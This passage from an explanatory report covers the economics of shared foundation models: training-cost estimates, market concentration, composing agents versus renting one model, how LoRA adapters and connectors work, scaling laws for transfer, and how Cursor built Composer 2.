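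The formula also gives the output lost by training separate models. Suppose a company divides both budgets equally among m models, one for each task. Each model's output is proportional to (I/m) × (T/m)ᶜ, and together they produce I × Tᶜ/mᶜ. If c is 1, ten separate models produce a tenth as much as one shared model that is equally useful for all ten tasks.

The separate models could match the general model only if training devoted to one task were m times as effective for that task as the same amount of general training. That would be true if the ten tasks had nothing in common, because a general model could devote only a tenth of its training to each. But if the tasks overlap as much as Ngo thought, much of the general model's training is useful for all of them, so the size of its advantage depends on how much training transfers between tasks.

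The trade-off typically holds over only a few orders of magnitude. Epoch AI shows that the result can still hold, because a developer who scales up training and running together never needs an extreme ratio between them. A more basic limit is that producing anything takes some minimum amount of computation, so for any given product, more training must eventually stop bringing gains. That point presumably comes early for a simple job like sorting email, so a small separate model loses little. The economic model also holds prices fixed, but in practice a large supply of cheap legal memos would make each memo worth less.

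### What the shared model costs

F is hard to estimate because developers rarely publish it and analysts count different things. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimated that the final training run for OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $40 million, counting electricity and hardware depreciation during the run. Buying that hardware cost about $800 million. The smaller figure is better for amortization, since the developer keeps the chips for other work, but a newcomer has to raise something closer to the larger amount or rent the hardware. Estimates based on rental prices were, on average, about twice as high as those based on depreciation and electricity.

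Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of training leading models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, which would bring the largest run to about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Growth seems to have slowed a little. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch's estimates up to July 2026 and puts the most expensive run in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4, or about a doubling each year. But the estimates cover only some models, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that the developers of the most capable systems increasingly withhold the details needed for such estimates.

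The newest model is not always the most expensive to train. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, GPT-5's final training run used less computing than GPT-4.5's, although its whole development probably used more once experiments are included.

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that three AI developers spent most of their research computing budgets on experiments and other work besides final training runs. Final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research computing spending in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. The shares were 12.3% and 22.6% at two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax. The rest went on trying out ideas at various scales, generating training data and training models that the companies never released. The estimates use company filings for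 two of the three developers. They have wide error bars, and MiniMax's share depends heavily on a guess about one video model.

For a pioneer, then, F may be about ten times the cost of the final run, and the break-even number of uses rises in proportion. A follower can learn from the pioneer which ideas work and skip many of the failures. If followers save money this way, final runs should make up a larger share of their research spending. Denain and Wu find that this holds for MiniMax but not for Z.ai. Cheap imitation would lower the cost of bespoke models as well as shared ones, which would reduce the saving from sharing.

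Even so, the first premise holds for a very pessimistic choice of F. Thomson Reuters built on Qwen, a family of downloadable models developed by the Chinese company Alibaba. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of more than 150,000 published models derived from Qwen. Suppose the family had cost as much as all of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. Sharing would still pay if each derived model saved its builder an average of about $33,000 over training from scratch. Many of these are probably hobby projects that nobody would have paid to train from scratch, but a few hundred serious products that each saved tens of millions of dollars would be enough to cover the cost.

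Total spending has since grown far beyond these figures. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. These sums include the cost of running models for customers, so they are not estimates of F, but they suggest how few companies can afford to compete.

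### Why there may be few suppliers

Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, similarly divide costs into a large fixed cost for pretraining, a smaller fixed cost for each area of application, and a low cost per query. They conclude that the industry has strong economies of scale, because average cost falls as volume grows. It also has economies of scope, because one model can serve many kinds of use for less than several models can.

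If F rises faster than the market, fewer developers can survive. Suppose customers pay $60 billion a year above the cost of running models, and a leading developer must spend $10 billion a year on research and training. The market can then support at most six developers. If the required spending triples while the market only doubles, it can support at most four. Korinek and Vipra describe this as a growing force towards natural monopoly, in which a single supplier can serve the whole market most cheaply. They also describe a feedback loop specific to AI, in which the company with the best model uses it to build the next one faster.

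At the time, though, they found fierce competition. Their first draft, in September 2023, described a market that GPT-4 dominated. Fourteen months later, 16 developers had models that surpassed the original GPT-4, and in blind comparisons users preferred the top-ranked model to the fourth-ranked one only about 58% of the time. Many observers thought prices barely covered running costs. Two years on, Stanford HAI reports that the gap between the top models is still shrinking, even as fewer organisations produce them. The market has not tipped to one supplier, and nobody can tell from the cost structure alone whether it will.

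Some developers give their models away. Because an extra copy costs almost nothing, a price of zero spreads the benefit furthest, but somebody has to cover F another way. Korinek and Vipra point out that Meta could afford to release its Llama models because it earned its money from advertising. That arrangement can end whenever the company's interests change. In April 2026 Meta introduced Muse Spark, a model without downloadable weights.

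### Renting one model or composing several

Sharing a model reduces the cost of training, but the break-even formula has no term for how a product is put together. One general model that everyone rents spreads F over as many uses as possible, and may reduce a to the cost of writing instructions and testing the result. If the second premise is right and reuse means composition, some other saving must make several parts better than one. The table compares three arrangements that can all use the same expensive pretraining.

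| Arrangement | Cost of each new use | Running cost | When a better base arrives | Separate parts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rented general model | Instructions and tests | The supplier's price, even for easy queries | Switch and test again | No |
| A fine-tuned copy for each use | Training and tests | Lower if the copy is small and busy | Train again or fall behind | No |
| Several models working together | Making and connecting the parts | Low for routine work, higher for hard cases | Replace parts one at a time, if the interfaces allow it | Yes |

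In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind think combining agents will often be a better approach than relying on one. Their "patchwork hypothesis" is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear in a network of agents that each fall short of it. In one of their examples, an agent coordinates the work on a financial report. It asks a second agent to find market news and company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to write and run code that analyses trends. The coordinator then writes the report, which none of the agents could have produced alone.

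The economic argument is that a leading model is far too expensive for most tasks, so businesses choose a cheaper one that is good enough. Even if leading models became much cheaper, specialised ones might still be slightly cheaper. Demand would then support many kinds of agents, along with systems that route each task to a suitable one. Common standards for connecting agents would lower the cost of combining them, and if that cost fell to almost nothing, networks of agents could grow very quickly.

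This argument is about running costs and the cost of connecting parts. It does not depend on the saving from shared training, and the two are compatible only because specialised agents can also share a base model. Tomašev and colleagues say that the agents may be copies of a single base model and that much of their specialisation comes from the tools and instructions around it. The four agents in the financial example could all be the same rented model in different roles.

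They also doubt that a patchwork would be easy to oversee, which bears on the third premise. They worry that general intelligence could emerge from such a network without anyone noticing, since there would be no single system to test. They also expect it to be hard to trace responsibility for what a large group of agents does.

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* argues for composing small models. It observes that an agent, a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of steps, mostly uses the model for a few repetitive jobs. Careful instructions confine a large general model to a small fraction of what it can do, but the customer still pays for the whole model on every call. A company could instead log those calls, fine-tune a small model for each common type, and use the small models in place of the large one. The paper calls this "Lego-like" composition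 and estimates that fine-tuning a small model takes only a few hours of chip time.

Small models also have an advantage when other software has to read their output. An agent that calls a database must format every request correctly. It doesn't need to write in other formats, and being able to may cause errors, so a model trained to use only one format can be more reliable.

The paper itself raises the main objection, that a large model will always understand language better than a small one of the same generation. It answers partly with cases in which small models match much larger ones, but many of those comparisons are with older models. They show that a small model may be able to replace last year's large one, which is useful to a company that was happy with it, but not that a small model will still be good enough as customers come to expect more.

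*Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, recommends the common compromise of using small models by default and calling a large one when necessary. At the law firm's invented prices, if the small model tries every page and passes a fifth of them to the large model, the average cost is 0.2 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.6 cents a page, 70% less than using the large model for everything. The survey would reserve the large model for the most difficult cases, including long chains of reasoning and safety-critical judgements. This is awkward for an overseer, because the component with the least bounded competence handles the cases where mistakes matter most.

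Other writers think the separate agents are temporary. In their view, people specialise and trade because they cannot copy knowledge from one person to another. A lawyer who needs some chemistry has to hire a chemist or spend years studying. Once an AI system has learned chemistry, it can share its weights as a file, so AI specialists would not need to trade. They also think specialised systems rarely stay ahead for long. A company tunes a model for diagnosis or legal reasoning that beats the general models, but a few months later a new general model does better at that task and at everything else.

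The argument for one shared model is weakest where it moves from copying models to combining their knowledge. Someone who has a chemistry model and copies a law model ends up with two separate models. Getting one model that covers both subjects still requires training it on both, and further training can damage a model's existing abilities. Some knowledge should not be combined at all. A law firm's client files cannot go into a model that its competitors also use, however much the files would improve it. Even a model that could do every job would need the documents for the current one, and it can process only a limited amount at once.

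The argument for a single model is stronger on quality, as long as general models keep improving quickly. The argument for small models is that they are the cheapest way to get adequate work, and the two arguments can both be right. The remaining disagreement is over how much work needs the best available model, and whether the savings on the rest will stay large enough to matter. At the fast end of Epoch's range, the price of running the law firm's general model would fall from 2 cents a page to 0.2 cents within a year, which is what the specialised model costs to run today. A company with a billion pages might still specialise, but most firms would find that the engineers' time cost more than they could save.

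Companies may also compose systems for reasons that have little to do with computing costs, such as keeping client data apart or avoiding dependence on one supplier. Savings on the training cost F can't be the reason, because companies would save just as much if they all rented one model.

### When the base model goes out of date

Base models become outdated quickly, but all of these calculations count the cost of adaptation only once. Korinek and Vipra counted seven updates from OpenAI in the 20 months after GPT-4 came out. Over that period, the cost of generating a given amount of output fell by 92%. A builder who fine-tuned the original version would soon have been paying more for worse results than a competitor who had switched to the latest version.

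Bespoke models age too, so this doesn't favour bespoke training. If every model needs replacing each year, the break-even formula applies to each year separately, with F, a and b as annual costs. Builders who fine-tune lose out because they must pay for the adaptation again, while a customer who rents a general model gets the improvements after some testing. If the law firm's $90,000 model lasts six months, the firm must review 5 million pages in that time to break even, before allowing for falling prices.

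Some of the investment carries over. A builder can reuse its test cases on the next base model, and often its training data as well. Its staff's sense of where a particular model tends to go wrong is harder to carry over. Xu and colleagues study what happens when this experience lowers the cost of adapting later models from the same family. In their mathematical model, a developer sells to a builder in one period and faces a new rival in the next. Suppose the builder could then adapt the first developer's new model for $1 million and the rival's for $3 million. At the same price, the rival's model would have to be worth $2 million more to win the builder over. If the builder finds the two models equally good, the first developer can charge up to $2 million more than the rival before losing the sale.

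A developer that foresees this may charge a low fee at first, so that the builder uses the model heavily and gains experience that makes it reluctant to switch. It may also limit what it publishes about its model, because tools and documentation that help the builder now can later help it adapt a rival's model. Xu and colleagues find that a rule requiring full openness can backfire. If openness makes the rival so attractive that the developer cannot keep the builder, the developer no longer has a reason to charge a low fee, and the higher fee can discourage adaptation in the first period. This problem can disappear if builders can carry their experience over to another model.

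Replaceability, one of the properties that help an overseer, therefore depends on cost as well as technical fit. A company may keep an old component even when it has a clean interface and a rival fits it, because relearning would cost too much. An overseer who wants to be able to replace a component could ask the builder to keep a second supplier's model adapted and tested, which means paying the adaptation cost twice.

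The rapid ageing of base models is also the best economic argument for composition. When a new base model comes out, a company with separate components can adopt it in just the roles where it performs better. Baldwin and Clark analyzed the value of this kind of option. The faster base models improve, the more often the option is worth using, provided the company can replace one component without retraining the rest.

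## How pretrained models are adapted, and what carries over

Sharing a base model saves money only if the cost of adapting it to one use, a, is well below the cost of training a model from scratch, b. Adaptation may take a few weeks of an engineer's time if the product needs only written instructions, but Thomson Reuters spent about $40 million on it. The cost depends partly on the method. It also depends on how much of what the model learned in pretraining is useful for the new job, because the builder has to pay for whatever doesn't carry over.

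Builders have four main methods, which differ in what they leave unchanged.

| Method | What the builder makes | What stays the same | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and tools | Text, and ordinary software around the model | Every weight | Delete the text |
| Adapter | A small set of added weights | The base model's own weights | Remove the adapter |
| Full fine-tuning | A new version of the whole model | The design of the network, but no particular weight | Go back to a saved copy of the base model |
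| Connector | A small network between two pretrained ones | The weights of both, unless the builder trains them later | Remove the connector, and with it the combined ability |

### Instructions and tools

A builder can leave the model unchanged and write instructions that accompany every request, perhaps with a few worked examples. The builder can also connect the model to other software through a surrounding program, which engineers call a harness. For instance, when the model outputs a request for a case search in an agreed format, the harness runs the search and adds the results to the text that the model processes next. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) from Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, describes a harness that lets the company's coding model read and edit files, run commands, and search the web or the customer's code.

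Instructions don't change the model's weights, so a builder can switch to a new base model by sending it the same text and testing again. But instructions mostly direct abilities that the model already has. GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-weight model from 2020, was known for picking up tasks from a few examples in its instructions, yet *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) reports that it did significantly better after fine-tuning. Long instructions also add to running costs. If a legal assistant needs 5,000 tokens of instructions to review a 500-token page, the model processes eleven times as much text as the page contains, unless the supplier can store and reuse its processing of the instructions.

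### How a low-rank adapter works

The method that Hu and colleagues introduced, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, has become the leading kind of adapter. Most of a language model's weights sit in matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. At each layer, the model represents a piece of text as a list of numbers x, and multiplies it by a matrix W to produce another list, h = Wx. With LoRA, the builder keeps W fixed, trains two thin matrices, B and A, and adds their product to it:

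W becomes W + BA, so h = Wx + BAx

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, which makes 16,777,216 weights. In an adapter of rank 16, A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns. A reduces the 4,096 numbers in x to 16, and B expands those 16 back to 4,096. Together they contain 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 weights, or 0.78% as many as W. Their product has the same dimensions as W, so the adapter can change every weight in W, but not independently, because every change has to be a combination of 16 patterns. A higher rank allows more patterns.

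At the start of training, A contains random numbers and B contains only zeros, so BA is zero and the model behaves exactly like the base model. Developers multiply BA by a constant divided by the rank so that they don't have to find new training settings each time they try a different rank.

Hu and colleagues expected so few patterns to be enough because earlier research had shown that a pretrained model can learn a task efficiently even when training can adjust it in only a few ways. In their tests, LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning on four models, including GPT-3. For GPT-3, a rank of one or two could be enough, although full rank would be as high as 12,288. Their tasks were fairly narrow, such as turning questions into database queries and summarising chats.

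LoRA saves more memory than computation. During training, the software keeps several extra numbers for every weight it may change. By fixing most of the weights, Hu and colleagues reduced the memory they needed to train GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. The computation falls by only about a third, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). For a matrix with N rows and N columns, each step of full fine-tuning takes about N² multiplications to compute the output, N² to pass the error signal back to earlier layers, and N² to work out how each weight should change. LoRA replaces the last N² with a small amount of work on A and B, so an adapter of rank R needs 2N² + 6NR in total, which is 67% of the original 3N² for the 4,096-by-4,096 matrix at rank 16.

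### Serving many customers from one base

Adapters also need little storage. Hu and colleagues made a 35-megabyte adapter for GPT-3, which itself takes up 350 gigabytes. A hundred adapted versions need about 354 gigabytes if they share the base model, and 35 terabytes if each is a full copy.

A supplier can run an adapter in two ways. The first is to calculate W + BA in advance and store the result, so the adapted model runs exactly as fast as the original. Earlier adapters added layers that the chip had to work through in sequence, which slowed a small model by 21% to 30% when it handled one short request at a time. To switch customers, the supplier subtracts BA and adds the product of another customer's matrices, but the merged model can serve only one customer's version at a time.

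The alternative is to keep W and the adapters separate. A server loads the base model once and keeps many adapters in memory beside it. Requests from different customers arrive together, each labelled with its adapter. At each layer, the server multiplies all the requests by W in one batch, then adds to each the BAx from its own adapter. Chips running a language model spend much of their time fetching weights from memory, and a single fetch of W serves every request in the batch. Thinking Machines Lab notes that vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running models, support this.

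Sharing a server also reduces the cost of idle chips. A law firm that processes 100 pages an hour on a chip rented for $2 an hour pays 2 cents a page. If 50 such firms each have their own adapter for the same base model, they can share one chip and pay 0.04 cents a page, provided that the chip can handle 5,000 pages an hour. With full fine-tuning, each firm would need its own copy of the model in memory, so small customers couldn't pool their demand like this.

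Only customers who use the same base model get this saving, because an adapter fits only the model it was trained for. A supplier can serve a thousand adapters cheaply on one popular base, but not if each adapter needs a different base. Cheap serving therefore gives builders a reason, beyond any saving in training, to choose the same base as everyone else, so their different products will share nearly all their weights.

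### Full fine-tuning

Full fine-tuning usually involves one or more of three kinds of training. In continued pretraining, the model keeps learning to predict the next token, but from text about one field. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate good answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

Cursor made Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.04 trillion weights, of which 32 billion are active at a time. Cursor first trained the model on text that was mostly code, then did a short phase of supervised fine-tuning, and then trained it in simulated sessions with the same tools it would have in Cursor's product. On Cursor's own benchmark, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0% and Composer 2 scored 61.3%.

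The improvement on public tests is harder to interpret. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of programming problems, Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1% in Cursor's harness (the software around the model) and Composer 2 scored 73.7%. But Kimi K2.5's developer reports 73.0% with its own harness, so some of the gain on that test may come from fitting the model to the harness. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a command line, Composer 2 scored more than ten points above both reported scores for Kimi K2.5.

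Cursor also tested whether continued pretraining helps the reinforcement learning that follows it. It gave three copies of a smaller Qwen model small, medium and large amounts of continued pretraining on code, then put each through the same supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The copies with lower loss, which predicted code more accurately, then earned higher rewards. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush, who works at Cursor, concludes that better base knowledge reliably makes a better agent, though three copies of one model are weak evidence that the effect is reliable. Still, the result suggests that reinforcement learning builds on broad knowledge rather than replacing it, which makes an expensive shared base model more valuable to builders who plan a lot of training of their own.

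Reinforcement learning could change any of Composer 2's weights, but each update changed them little. Cursor sent its servers only the differences between successive versions, which compressed to a few gigabytes for the trillion-weight model. Small numerical changes can still have large effects on what a model does, and they accumulate over a long training run. Baxter and Germani (2026) point out in *Foundational values for foundation models* that reuse is a matter of degree, since more extensive adaptation leaves less of the original model.

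### When an adapter is enough

An adapter can store only a limited amount of information. Thinking Machines Lab trained adapters with ranks from 1 to 512 on Llama and Qwen models, using an instruction-following dataset and a reasoning dataset. High-rank adapters learned about as fast as full fine-tuning and ended with about the same loss. Low-rank adapters kept up at first but then learned more slowly, and the lower the rank, the sooner they slowed. Baseten, a company that hosts models, found the same pattern in a smaller test. Most of its adapters matched full fine-tuning throughout, but those of ranks 1 and 4 fell behind when the training set reached 30,000 examples.

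An adapter's performance also depends on which matrices it modifies. Hu and colleagues had modified only the attention layers, which combine information from different places in the text. Thinking Machines Lab got better results by modifying the layers between them, which contain most of a model's weights. An adapter with 240 million weights in those layers beat one with 250 million in the attention layers.

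For reinforcement learning, even rank 1 was enough to match full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines Lab explains this by estimating how much information there is to learn. With the usual algorithms, each attempt at a task ends in a single score, which provides about one bit. One experiment used about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each, so the model had at most 320,000 bits to absorb. A rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-weight model in that experiment has 3 million weights. At 2 bits per weight, a figure from earlier research, the adapter could store almost 20 times as much as it needed to.

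Harvey chose an adapter for Tenet, which fits this estimate because Harvey had few tasks to train on. However, grading each piece of work against many criteria provides more information than a single pass or fail.

*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman et al., 2025) found that LoRA at its standard low ranks fell substantially short of full fine-tuning in programming and mathematics, both with about 100,000 prompts and responses and with about 20 billion tokens of continued pretraining. The storage estimate predicts the shortfall in continued pretraining, because that much text can contain more information than an adapter can store. A token of text carries roughly one bit, so 20 billion tokens could contain up to 20 billion bits. Even a rank-256 adapter on every layer of the 8-billion-weight model, with 700 million weights, could store only about 1.4 billion. This comparison exaggerates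 the problem, since a model can learn from text without memorising it, but the gap is wide.

The two groups' results are harder to reconcile on the smaller dataset, and differences in rank and training settings probably explain part of the disagreement. Biderman and colleagues also found that adapters preserved more of the base model's performance on other tasks, though *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* traces some forgetting to changes that LoRA introduces.

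An organisation that wants to teach a model how to do legal work can probably use an adapter. If it wants the model to learn a whole library of case law, it may have to train all the weights, or keep the library outside the model and give the model a tool to search it.

### Joining two pretrained networks

Pretraining a language model that can also process images is expensive to do from scratch. A builder can instead take an image network and a language model that others have already pretrained, and train a small connector between them.

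The image network converts each region of a picture into a list of numbers. The language model cannot use these lists directly, because they may be the wrong length and it has not learned what the numbers represent. The connector converts each list into the kind the language model uses to represent words. If the image network produces lists of 1,024 numbers and the language model takes lists of 4,096, the connector can be a single 1,024 × 4,096 matrix. This matrix has about 4.2 million weights, or 0.06% as many as a language model with 7 billion.

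To train the connector, the builder uses captioned pictures and keeps both networks fixed. The language model receives a picture translated by the connector and predicts its caption. The error signal passes back through the language model without changing it and adjusts only the connector. Builders often then train the joined networks together, which changes both somewhat.

This method comes closest to building a system from existing parts, since different organisations can make the two networks without contact. But for a picture divided into 500 regions, about two million numbers pass through the connector, and a person cannot read them as they could read a transcript from a speech recogniser. Replacing the image network also means training a new connector, although that takes little computation compared with training either network. And the language model can't recover details that the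 image network discarded. If the image network learned to recognise animals and furniture but ignores small print, a better language model won't help the product read scanned contracts.

### How much data and time pretraining saves

All four methods depend on the model having learned something useful in pretraining. Researchers measure how much pretraining helps by comparing a pretrained model with one that has the same design but starts from random weights.

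An early comparison, *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (He, Girshick and Dollár, 2018), found that pretraining helped less than most people assumed. It tested networks that find and mark objects in photographs. At the time, researchers nearly always started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled pictures. The paper compared this with starting from random weights, using different numbers of training photographs. The scores below, from 0 to 100, measure how accurately the network draws boxes around objects.

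| Training photographs | Pretrained | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 41.1 | 41.3 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 26.0 | 25.9 |
| 3,500 | 16.0 | 9.3 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.5 |

Networks trained from scratch caught up with pretrained ones if they had about 10,000 photographs or more, but they took longer. With all 118,000, they were still behind after 180,000 training steps, scoring 36.8 against the pretrained network's 40.3, and drew level only after about 500,000. With 10,000, they needed 220,000 steps to reach a score that the pretrained network reached in 60,000. With only 1,000, extra training never closed the gap, and tuning the settings raised the score only to 5.4.

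The extra training took roughly as much computation as the pretraining. Pretraining therefore saved no computation overall for a builder with enough photographs and only one use for the network. It was worthwhile because thousands of researchers could start from the same ImageNet network without repeating the pretraining, which amortized the original computation over all their projects.

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, put a number on the saving for language models. At OpenAI, they trained models to predict code in the programming language Python. Some started from random weights and others from pretraining on ordinary text. For each pretrained model, they worked out how much additional Python a model of the same size would have needed, starting from scratch, to do equally well. They called this the effective data transferred, and found that it followed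 a simple formula:

D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

Here D_F is the amount of Python used for fine-tuning, in characters, and N is the number of weights. The best-fitting constants were k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38.

For a model with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python, about as much as a short book, the formula gives 19,000 × 300,000^0.18 × 40,000,000^0.38, or about 142 million characters. Pretraining on text was therefore worth about 475 times as much Python as the builder had. The fit is rough; Hernandez and colleagues' measured curves for the same case suggest a factor of about 1,000.

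Python code is free to download, but specialised data often isn't. If a builder had to pay someone a cent a character to write such data, the builder's 300,000 characters would cost $3,000, and the 142 million characters that pretraining replaced would cost $1.4 million. For a builder with little data, much of the difference between a and b may be the price of the data that pretraining replaces.

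The exponents imply that ten times as much Python increases the effective data transferred only 1.5-fold. The multiplier therefore drops from 475 to about 72, so pretraining helps most when data is scarce. Making the model ten times larger increases the transfer 2.4-fold, about as much as a hundred times more Python would. This favours large shared models, because each builder gains more from the pretraining of a larger model.

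The content of the pretraining data matters too. When half of the data was code in other programming languages, the fitted constants changed to k = 210,000 and α = 0.096, while β stayed the same. These raise the multiplier for the model with 40 million weights to about 1,800, nearly four times the value for text alone.

Hernandez and colleagues also extended the formula to a model the size of GPT-3. They estimated that pretraining on text would be worth 370 million characters of Python before the model had seen any Python examples, and that 300 characters of examples would multiply that by 2.8. This may partly explain why a few examples in the instructions can help a large model so much. They call the calculation speculative because it assumes that examples in the instructions work like training data and goes far beyond the sizes they tested. They measured transfer only to Python, so the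 constants for law or medicine could be quite different.

### When the builder has plenty of data

Hernandez and colleagues found that pretraining on text made their smallest models worse at Python when there was enough Python to train on. Models with a million weights did better when trained from scratch once they had more than about 100 million characters of Python. The pretrained models never caught up, even with 10 or 100 times as much data as a model of that size can normally use. They call this ossification, as if the weights had become fixed in a state suited to text. They did little tuning for this case and said that large models might behave differently.

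Peña and Herbold (2026), in *Pre-Training on Software Engineering Texts*, compared continuing to train published models with training from scratch, a comparison that matters to an organisation with a large archive. They collected 18.5 billion tokens of text that people write about software, such as bug reports and technical questions, and removed the code. They then trained twelve language models, with 108 million to 3.2 billion weights, starting once from the published weights and once from random ones.

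After 3.3 billion tokens of training, the models that started from published weights scored 1.5 percentage points higher than the published models on average across 20 software-related tasks, while those that started from scratch scored 9.4 points lower. On tests of general language understanding, the models that started from scratch were about ten points below the published models, and those that started from published weights changed little on average.

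The average overstates the benefit of reuse. Two of the twelve models learned almost nothing when trained from scratch, and without them the shortfall on software tasks is about 3.5 points. Peña and Herbold also used the same learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, for both the pretrained models and those trained from scratch. That rate was a tenth of what the developers of BERT, one of the twelve, had originally used, and was probably too low for training from scratch.

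Peña and Herbold conclude that training from scratch is competitive only for small models trained on a lot of text. A model with 125 million weights scored 73.3% when trained from scratch on 11.7 billion tokens, 73.5% when the same training started from its published weights, and 71.1% with the published weights alone. On the software tasks, only ModernBERT large did better when trained from scratch than after continued pretraining, and its published version scored higher than both. Peña and Herbold also cite PubMedBERT, a medical model trained from scratch on abundant medical text, which outperformed an adapted general model.

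The amount of data needed to train a model depends on the model's size. A few billion tokens may be enough for a small model that sorts bug reports, so an organisation with a good archive can reasonably train its own. A model large enough to draft a merger memo needs far more text than any law firm owns. Organisations therefore still train their own models mainly for small, narrow components, which are also the easiest for an overseer to test.

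Continued pretraining on software text made hardly any difference for the newer and larger models. Peña and Herbold suggest that general pretraining may already be enough for tasks involving such text. If so, a builder who starts from a good recent model may need neither custom training nor much adaptation.

### When the target is far from the pretraining data

More general pretraining may not help with an unfamiliar task. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) describes the limit with a formula for the loss after fine-tuning, which in simplified form is

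L = (P + G) × f^(−β) + E

P is the part of the loss that shrinks towards zero as pretraining grows. The variable f is the amount of fine-tuning data, and β is a fitted constant, though not the same one as in the earlier formula. E is the unpredictability of the data, which no model can remove. G is the transfer gap. If G is zero, enough pretraining brings the loss down to E with very little fine-tuning data. If G is large, the builder can reduce the loss further only by collecting more data from the target field.

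Muscle signals are a good test of whether the benefits of pretraining carry over, because they are very different from text. *EMG-FM-Bench* (2026) compares pretrained models with the same models trained from scratch at classifying electrical recordings from muscles. The pretrained versions were more accurate in 106 of 171 comparisons, or 62%. The benefit varied between models: pretraining raised average accuracy by 6.3 points for TimesFM, which Google developed for forecasting, but by only 2.3 for UniTS. A builder in this field would have reason to try both a pretrained model and one trained from scratch.

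Including data from the target field in pretraining doesn't guarantee transfer either. *Evaluating Progress in Graph Foundation Models* (2026), which examines models for networks of connected items, reports that some models transferred poorly even to datasets included in their pretraining, possibly because data from other fields had dominated their training.

A builder can also add specialised data during pretraining instead of waiting until fine-tuning. Baek, Maini and colleagues tested this at DatologyAI, a company that prepares training data, in *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026). They pretrained models with a billion weights on 200 billion tokens, mostly web text. In some runs, they mixed in 300 million tokens of chemistry, written music or mathematical proofs, repeated until it made up as much as 5% of the total. They then fine-tuned every model on the same specialised data.

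The early exposure reduced the final loss by 2.0% for music, 1.5% for proofs and 0.8% for chemistry. On proofs, the model outperformed one three times its size that was trained on the specialised data only in fine-tuning. In a separate experiment on English-to-Japanese translation, the benefit of including translations early grew from about 2% to 5% as the researchers reduced Japanese from 10% to 0.1% of the rest of the pretraining text.

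Baek and colleagues attribute most of the benefit to less memorisation. A model that trains only on a small specialised dataset soon starts to memorise it, and in their tests performance on new examples got worse after about five passes. When the same data made up a small part of a general mixture, the model could go through it more than 30 times and still benefit. Very small datasets were an exception, and with 3 million tokens of music, repetition eventually did more harm than good.

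This finding weakens the case that cheap adaptation will keep specialised knowledge in separate parts. To get the benefit, a builder must either do its own pretraining or give its private data to a company that does. The specialised knowledge is then spread through the base model's weights, and nobody can detach it as they could an adapter.

The cost will deter most builders. Baek and colleagues estimate that pretraining the smaller model pays for itself, through lower running costs, after about a trillion tokens of use. At 500 tokens a page, a law firm that reviews a million pages a day would take more than five years to reach that point. The larger model in the comparison was also pretrained on only 200 billion tokens, while a builder could download one trained on tens of trillions. The experiments are therefore better evidence about when to introduce specialised data than about whether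 a company should pretrain its own model.

Builders can't easily tell in advance how far their field is from the pretraining data. Baek and colleagues found that several standard measures of similarity gave different answers about which of the three fields was closest to web text. Only the loss after fine-tuning ranked the fields by how much they gained from early exposure. *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026), which compares adapted general models with specialised ones at outlining features such as polyps in medical images, also finds that distance is a poor guide to difficulty. The polyp images that differed most from the pretraining data, by the general model's internal measure, were the easiest.

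In that study, specialised models were competitive on images like those they had trained on, but not on images from elsewhere. A hospital that tests only on its own scans could therefore conclude that pretraining adds nothing, then find that its specialised model does worse on images from a new scanner. A fair trial needs test cases from outside the builder's usual data. To limit the expense, the builder can start with a small part of its data. Hernandez and colleagues suggest fine-tuning on 1% and then 10% of the available data, and using the improvement between the two to judge whether more data would be worth its cost.

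## What companies building on shared models do

Companies that build on a shared model care about training costs, but also about speed, prices and control of their supply. Cursor and Harvey are a useful test of the cost argument. Both rented models for years and then adapted a downloadable model from Moonshot, but they ended up with quite different systems.

### Why Cursor wanted its own model

Cursor began as a code editor that sold access to other companies' models. Two of its suppliers, OpenAI and Anthropic, also sell coding tools to the same programmers. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) describes the financial pressure this put on Cursor. By March 2026 Cursor had more than a million daily users and around 50,000 business customers, but was reportedly losing money on individual subscriptions. Cursor estimated that someone paying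 Anthropic $200 a month for Claude Code could use about $5,000 worth of computing. That estimate comes from a competitor, and few subscribers probably use that much. Still, a company that pays its supplier by the token can't match that flat fee for long.

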